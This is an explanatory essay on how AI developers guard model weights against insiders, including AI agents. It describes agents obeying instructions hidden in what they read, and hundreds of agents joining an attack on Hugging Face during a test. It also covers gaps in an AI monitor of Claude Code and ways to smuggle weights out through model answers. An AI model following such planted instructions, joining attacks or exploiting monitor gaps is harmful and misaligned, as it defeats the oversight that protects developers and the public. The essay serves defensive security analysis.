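AI agents now log in as well as people. These programs use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by running commands and editing code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal engineering platform. That figure counts running agents whatever their level of access, so it does not show how many could open a checkpoint.

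Every agent needs an account to do anything, and how a company sets up those accounts can make a count of privileged users almost meaningless. Suppose a company has 300 people with privileged access and 30,000 agents that need some of the same rights. The agents could do the same work under any of three arrangements, but the count would differ. If each agent works through the account of the engineer who started it, the count stays at 300. If all the agents share one account, it rises to 301. If each gets its own, it rises to 30,300 and changes by the minute as agents start and finish.

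The arrangements with the fewest accounts also make it hardest to tell who acted. When agents borrow an engineer's account, the log can't easily show whether the engineer or an agent copied a file. When 30,000 agents share one account, the log can't show which of them acted, the same problem the CIA had with shared passwords. Separate accounts give the clearest record, but the company needs software to create, limit and close them, and whoever administers that software becomes very powerful.

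It would be more useful to count the people who can direct the agents. They include the engineers who give the agents tasks and those who maintain the agents' tools, just as the NSA's automation plan would have left power with whoever could edit the programs. They may also include people with no rights on the cluster, because agents read web pages, error reports and code comments, and sometimes follow instructions hidden there. An outsider who can write what an agent reads may be able to use its access briefly.

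An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a one-in-a-million chance per day of misusing its access, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misuses it is about 3 per cent on any day and 59 per cent over 30 days. These odds are invented, and independence is an even weaker assumption for agents than for human administrators, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its flaws. Human administrators differ in temperament, and some would report a colleague's plot.

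Many copies of an AI agent can go wrong together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Because the agents were not administering a cluster, the proportion is weak evidence of how agents doing routine engineering would behave.

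OpenAI wrote in August that, immediately after the incident, it had stopped all tasks in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Models had evidently been doing both on the machines where OpenAI develops their successors. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one, at what it called great cost and delay to its research. In 2013, the NSA had also cut privileged access first and reviewed it afterwards.

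## Which controls on administrators can AI developers use?

AI developers can use every control that agencies have tried on their administrators. One of them, a limit on outgoing data, should work better on a training cluster than at the NSA because a model is so large. Developers say they already use several of these controls. But Anthropic's published security standard leaves out the employees who can access the systems that handle its model weights, who are the people these controls most need to cover.

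### Inventory and temporary rights

The NSA had never properly counted its privileged accounts, so it could not show that it had cut their number. A developer has to count copies of its models as well as accounts. When the training program saves a checkpoint, it can record the checkpoint's location, fingerprint and deletion date in a register. A second program can then search the storage for model-sized files missing from the register. The list of accounts has to include those of AI agents and of anyone who can edit the programs that read the weights.

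This inconveniences researchers little, except that they can no longer leave a spare checkpoint in a shared folder. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described a stricter version, in which technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside an approved area. These controls stop careless copying and some theft, but they don't restrain an administrator who can change them, so the people who maintain them belong on the list too.

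With a reliable list, the developer can replace permanent rights with temporary ones. Suppose 300 people can read a model's weights at any time, but each needs to do so for only two hours a week. If their rights expire after use, fewer than four people on average have access at any moment. A thief who steals an engineer's password will probably get no access with it. Temporary rights help less against insiders, because a dishonest engineer can wait for a legitimate task. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, also citing the danger of stolen credentials.

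A more ambitious approach is to stop people from handling the weights at all. Researchers would send instructions to a service that runs the model and returns the results. This suits a model better than an agency's files, because analysts have to read a report to use it, but researchers can use a model without reading its weights. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its former targets, the company listed a pilot of such a system for research and training among its candidate security projects in February 2026. It chose two other projects.

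The burden would fall on researchers who inspect or change the inside of a model, because they would have to wait for someone to add each new operation to the service. A service that ran any code they wrote would also run code that copied the weights.

### Second-person approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including two-party control over the model's weights. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second party must authorise the request, and the permission expires automatically. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar rule for its research clusters, where more than one person had to approve access to storage holding sensitive weights.

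These rules cover requests from people, but a training program reads the weights continually, and nobody can approve each read. An engineer who can change that program may not need to request access to the weights, so approving code changes matters as much as approving access. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and programmers have to sign their changes cryptographically, which shows whose key approved them. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. If the same model writes a change and helps review it, a flaw in the model could affect both the code and the review.

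Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, usually has to ask an employee before it runs a command that isn't on a list of permitted ones. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, because nearly all the commands are harmless and employees stop being careful. Most users also let the agent make code changes without asking. Boredom probably affects people who approve a colleague's actions as well as those who approve a program's.

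The time spent on approvals depends on how often people have to ask for them. Suppose 500 researchers each make three requests a week, and each request takes an approver five minutes and keeps the researcher waiting for twenty. The approvers spend 125 hours a week on this, about three people's full-time work. The researchers wait for 500 hours, equivalent to more than twelve full-time jobs, though they can do other work meanwhile. If the rule covers only copying raw weights, changing permissions and releasing encryption keys, there might be 30 requests a week, which would take approvers two and a half hours and keep people waiting for ten hours in total.

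Waiting for a second engineer in an emergency can be expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so waiting half an hour for the engineer to wake up wastes $100,000 if the whole cluster is idle. Keeping a second engineer on duty around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $500,000 each, they cost $2.5 million a year, as much as 25 such delays. A large developer can afford that, but a small one may have to rely on an emergency account and a review the next morning.

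### Logs that administrators cannot edit

A training cluster has one advantage over the NSA's network because its scheduler already records which program ran, under whose account and on which machines. If researchers also register the purpose of each large job, a monitor can compare what the job read with that purpose. The logs still have to go to a system where the cluster's administrators have no rights.

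Anthropic used an AI supervisor to monitor Claude Code. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a third program summarised the rest. One researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic did not test the filter that discarded its alarms. The supervisor checked earlier actions in a session as well as the latest one, so it covered more than a tenth of all actions. It could still miss a harmful command near the end of a session if it didn't run again afterwards. It also checked only for misbehaviour by the AI, so it would not have reviewed the same command if an engineer had typed it by hand.

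Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a much broader goal for 1 January 2027, called "eyes on everything". The company wants by then to have central records of all its critical AI development, and AI systems that search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The archive would hold many of the company's research secrets in one place, and whoever ran it would have an exceptionally wide view of the company. Ware's 1970 remedy, letting security staff control other people's access without having it themselves, would apply here.

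Heavy monitoring also has a drawback that is harder to measure. Researchers who know that a program reads everything they write may discuss half-formed ideas less, or discuss them on their own phones.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It called this its more experimental control in 2025. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. If a model has *N* parameters, stored at *b* bytes each, and data can leave at *r* bits per second, copying the model out takes

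*t* = 8*Nb* / *r* seconds.

A model of 1.05 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2.1 terabytes. Transferring it out takes 28 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 19 days at 10 megabits per second. The table compares the model with other things a thief might want, using assumed sizes for the code and the note.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
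|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2.1 terabytes | 28 minutes | 19 days |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 525 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 5 days |
| Training code | 50 megabytes | 0.04 seconds | 40 seconds |
| A research note | 10 kilobytes | Almost instantly | Under 0.01 seconds |

A 19-day transfer gives the security team time to notice a steady stream of data and cut it off. A thief could use only a tenth of the limit to look like normal traffic, but the transfer would then take more than six months, and the model might be out of date by the end. The limit has to apply to all connections combined, because a thief using ten connections at 10 megabits per second each could copy the model in two days.

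Exceptions can also weaken the limit. A developer can't wait 19 days to move a new model to another data centre, so it needs a faster route, and the people who control that route become some of the most privileged in the company. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described its controls as "preliminary", said it expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time, and listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. It has not published the rate.

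Servers that answer customers are harder to restrict, because their purpose is to send out data. At four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens a second, which might not be enough for a popular service. Someone who controls such a server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

A thief could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. To detect this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposed checking a sample of answers by running the model again and looking for differences that chance can't explain. It reported that this would slow the thief more than 200-fold on one model with 30 billion parameters. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic said the aim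 was to detect tampering, but such a check might also make hidden theft harder.

None of this protects training code or research notes. To make 50 megabytes of code take 19 days to leave the network, the developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 240 bits per second, or 30 characters a second shared by everyone, which is too slow for anyone to work. Linwei Ding stole small files of this kind from Google.

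A network limit doesn't stop a technician from carrying a drive out of the building either, and a drive the size of a wallet can hold 2.1 terabytes. To guard against this, the developer needs encrypted storage, locked racks and searches at the exit.

### Keeping the weights from the people who run the machines

Ordinary disk encryption doesn't stop administrators from reading data on a running server, because the server holds that data in decrypted form. Confidential computing is meant to stop them by having the processor encrypt its working memory with keys that the server's administrator can't read.

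The model's weights arrive at the server encrypted. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software that has started and signs it with a key built into the chip. It sends this signed statement, called an attestation, to a separate key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, the service releases the decryption key, and the program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory. If an administrator restarts the server with altered software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the service doesn't release the key.

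Using a list of approved programs moves trust to whoever approves the list. An engineer who can add a program to it can add one that saves the weights to an open disk. But a developer can watch a short list, and require several people to agree to any change, much more easily than it can watch everyone who logs in to thousands of servers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known system built on similar principles. It handles requests that need a larger AI model than an Apple device can run. Apple left out remote logins and general debugging tools, so its engineers have no privileged way into a running server, even during a serious fault. The servers keep no user data after answering a request. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect, and a device sends data only to servers it has verified are running that software.

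Apple designed this to protect its customers' requests, not its models. It also runs a stable service on its own hardware, whereas researchers on a training cluster change their code many times a day. If each change needs a new entry on the approved list, either the researchers wait or the approvals become automatic. A developer could start with the servers that handle customers' requests, where the software changes less often. In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying the use of confidential computing across the whole life of a model, but that was another candidate project it did not choose.

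Three groups of attacks published in 2025 showed that physical access to a server can be enough to defeat its hardware protections. In Battering RAM, researchers led from KU Leuven in Belgium put a device costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory to defeat protections made by Intel and AMD. WireTap and TEE.fail, from American researchers, recorded the traffic between processor and memory with equipment costing under $1,000. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on the processor's attestation.

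Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections. All three attacks require physical access to the server, so confidential computing still helps against an administrator who works remotely, but much less against a data-centre technician who has an hour alone at an open rack. The server-room rule would not have hindered Snowden, but it becomes important again when confidential computing hides the data from everyone at a keyboard.

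### RAND's five levels

Much of the current debate uses a scale from the RAND Corporation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing a model and groups attackers by the effort they can make. It then describes five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding group of attackers.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
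| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

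RAND's early priorities for developers included keeping the weights on fewer systems, reducing the number of people who could reach them and setting up insider-threat programmes. According to the report, no developer could reach the fifth security level (SL5) at the time, and getting there would probably need government help. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since been drafting what a developer would have to build.

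Company policies also use the levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from July 2026 recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once models can automate research or replace scarce experts in new biological weapons.

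*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3 today. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its protections, since level 3 is supposed to stop insiders and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the best-placed ones.

### Which insiders do the commitments cover?

Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic promises to make its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The promise covers basic insiders, who are employees with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excludes sophisticated insiders, who are employees with permanent access or the ability to request temporary access.

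The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on access, not skill. A host or storage administrator with permanent access to these systems counts as sophisticated even if he only plans to copy a file. So does anyone who can make a request under the two-party rule. These people still need a second party's approval, but because of the exclusion, Anthropic does not claim that the controls would stop them.

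Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the standard. Until then it had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic said the weapons danger it was concerned about came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a trick for bypassing the filters was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

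The first reason does not hold for an insider who publishes what he takes. Manning needed only one organisation to make her files available to everyone, and one administrator could do the same with a model. Most individuals could not run a very large model at home because the hardware is expensive, but other companies could offer it as a service. Theft also bypasses safeguards that are outside the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's reading of the company's report, the public model Claude Fable 5 and the invitation-only Mythos 5 have the same weights but different filters. An insider who copied those weights would have both models without their filters.

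Anthropic's second reason, that few employees could steal the weights, concerns how often theft is likely to happen. A small group can still account for much of the expected loss if each member can take the whole model.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave a different explanation, saying that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is more worrying than the first, but also more useful because it identifies work to be done.

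The 2026 policy recommends going much further. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue convincingly that malicious employees with the highest access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. The controls would cover everyone up to the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plans include "eyes on everything" and research into extreme security. It thinks its models could plausibly automate research as soon as early 2027, so there may be little time to bring its plans up to what it recommends.

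Anthropic describes the targets in its security roadmap as public goals against which it will grade itself, so they are not firm promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that the policy left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The roadmap does at least give dates, so outsiders can see when Anthropic misses or moves them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls, including least privilege, monitoring and independent audits, for models it rates as highly capable in a dangerous field. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it does not distinguish between insiders it covers and those it excludes. This might mean that it covers more insiders or only that its commitment is vaguer.

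| Commitment | Insiders covered | Insiders excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Employees who can't get access to systems that process weights | Employees who have that access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Staff in general, through access controls | None named |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Those covered by the RAND level it recommends for the model | None named separately |
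| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Insiders in general, including AI models that try to escape or sabotage | None named |

### Has anyone outside checked?

Outsiders have checked parts of these systems, but the public can learn little about administrators from those checks. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed its initial design for ASL-3 and suggested improvements, and that it holds several standard security certificates. It also hires specialists to attack its systems. Customers and the public mostly see only that these checks took place, and they can't tell from a certificate whether two colleagues working together, or one storage administrator acting alone, could steal a model.

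The July 2026 policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, without judging the outcomes. Independent reviewers must also see a nearly complete version of a risk report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. For other reports, this second review is optional unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

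METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what outside reviewers can add. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR did not review the security of the weights, so its criticism doesn't show that those controls are weak. For the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's review. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, so this was hardly an outside review.

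A lapse in another safeguard shows why such checks matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure in the filters on what the model would answer, not in the controls on access to the weights. Anthropic disclosed that failure itself. But the NSA reported some initiatives as complete when they had not achieved their aims, and it took auditors with a legal right to documents to discover this.

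### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security should stop, and must include insiders among them. The code recommends a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, approval of each person and program with access, and a review of that access at least every six months. It also recommends background checks for employees and contractors who can read or change the weights, or who manage the systems that control access to them. The second group includes administrators of identity systems and encryption keys. A company can substitute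 other measures if they achieve the same objective.

The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption is reasonable for the weights, since a thief would gain little from them, but an insider with access to the model might use that access to reach a better one on the same cluster.

In August 2026, when its powers to enforce these rules began, the European Commission sent requests for information about security practices. Such a request does not imply wrongdoing, but the Commission, unlike most outsiders, can fine a company for withholding information or giving a false answer. It could ask how many people can copy a model without a second person's approval, and whether that number has changed.

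### How a developer differs from an intelligence agency

Developers can't vet their staff the way an intelligence agency does. Most of their engineers have no government clearance, and many are foreign citizens whom an American agency would struggle to clear. A company can check references and criminal records, but it usually can't interview neighbours or require regular reports on an employee's finances. In February 2026, Anthropic listed continuous vetting for high-risk jobs among its candidate projects but did not select it. Weaker vetting may matter less than it seems, since Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all held clearances.

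Open research habits are harder to replace. AI researchers learn from each other's failed experiments, and a strict need-to-know rule would hide many of them. The 9/11 Commission criticised need-to-know for much the same reason. But these habits change as companies grow. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give complete risk reports to all its "regular-clearance" staff. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with a few omissions, because some of the information needs "greater internal compartmentalization".

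Rapid change also makes administrators hard to control. In 2017 the NSA was still finding networks it had not listed, and a cluster's software and storage can change weekly. Permissions quickly become outdated, and a monitor trained on last month's work will raise alarms about this month's. Developers therefore need access rights that expire by default more than an agency does, because nobody will have time to remove them all by hand.

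Cloud providers' staff are also potential insiders, but the developer doesn't employ them and can't directly monitor them. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this is not enough, because Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which own machines that run its models. It doesn't claim that any of these companies has attempted espionage. Given the attacks of 2025, the argument is strongest for people with physical access to the servers. A provider's own controls, contracts and reputation offer some protection, but a developer can't easily test them.

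A developer that built its own data centres could choose the staff, but would also be responsible for locks, guards and firmware. Anthropic added goals for physical security and the security of its computing platforms in October 2026, as it expanded its own data centres.

A developer could also copy an agency's closed network and cut the machines that hold the model weights off from the internet. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure how much research productivity was lost, though it had put little effort into the matching physical security. It now plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

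Anthropic has not published how much slower the work was. That figure would help other developers decide how much of their research could move onto a closed network. Insiders carried the files out of SIPRNet and NSANet, which were also closed networks.
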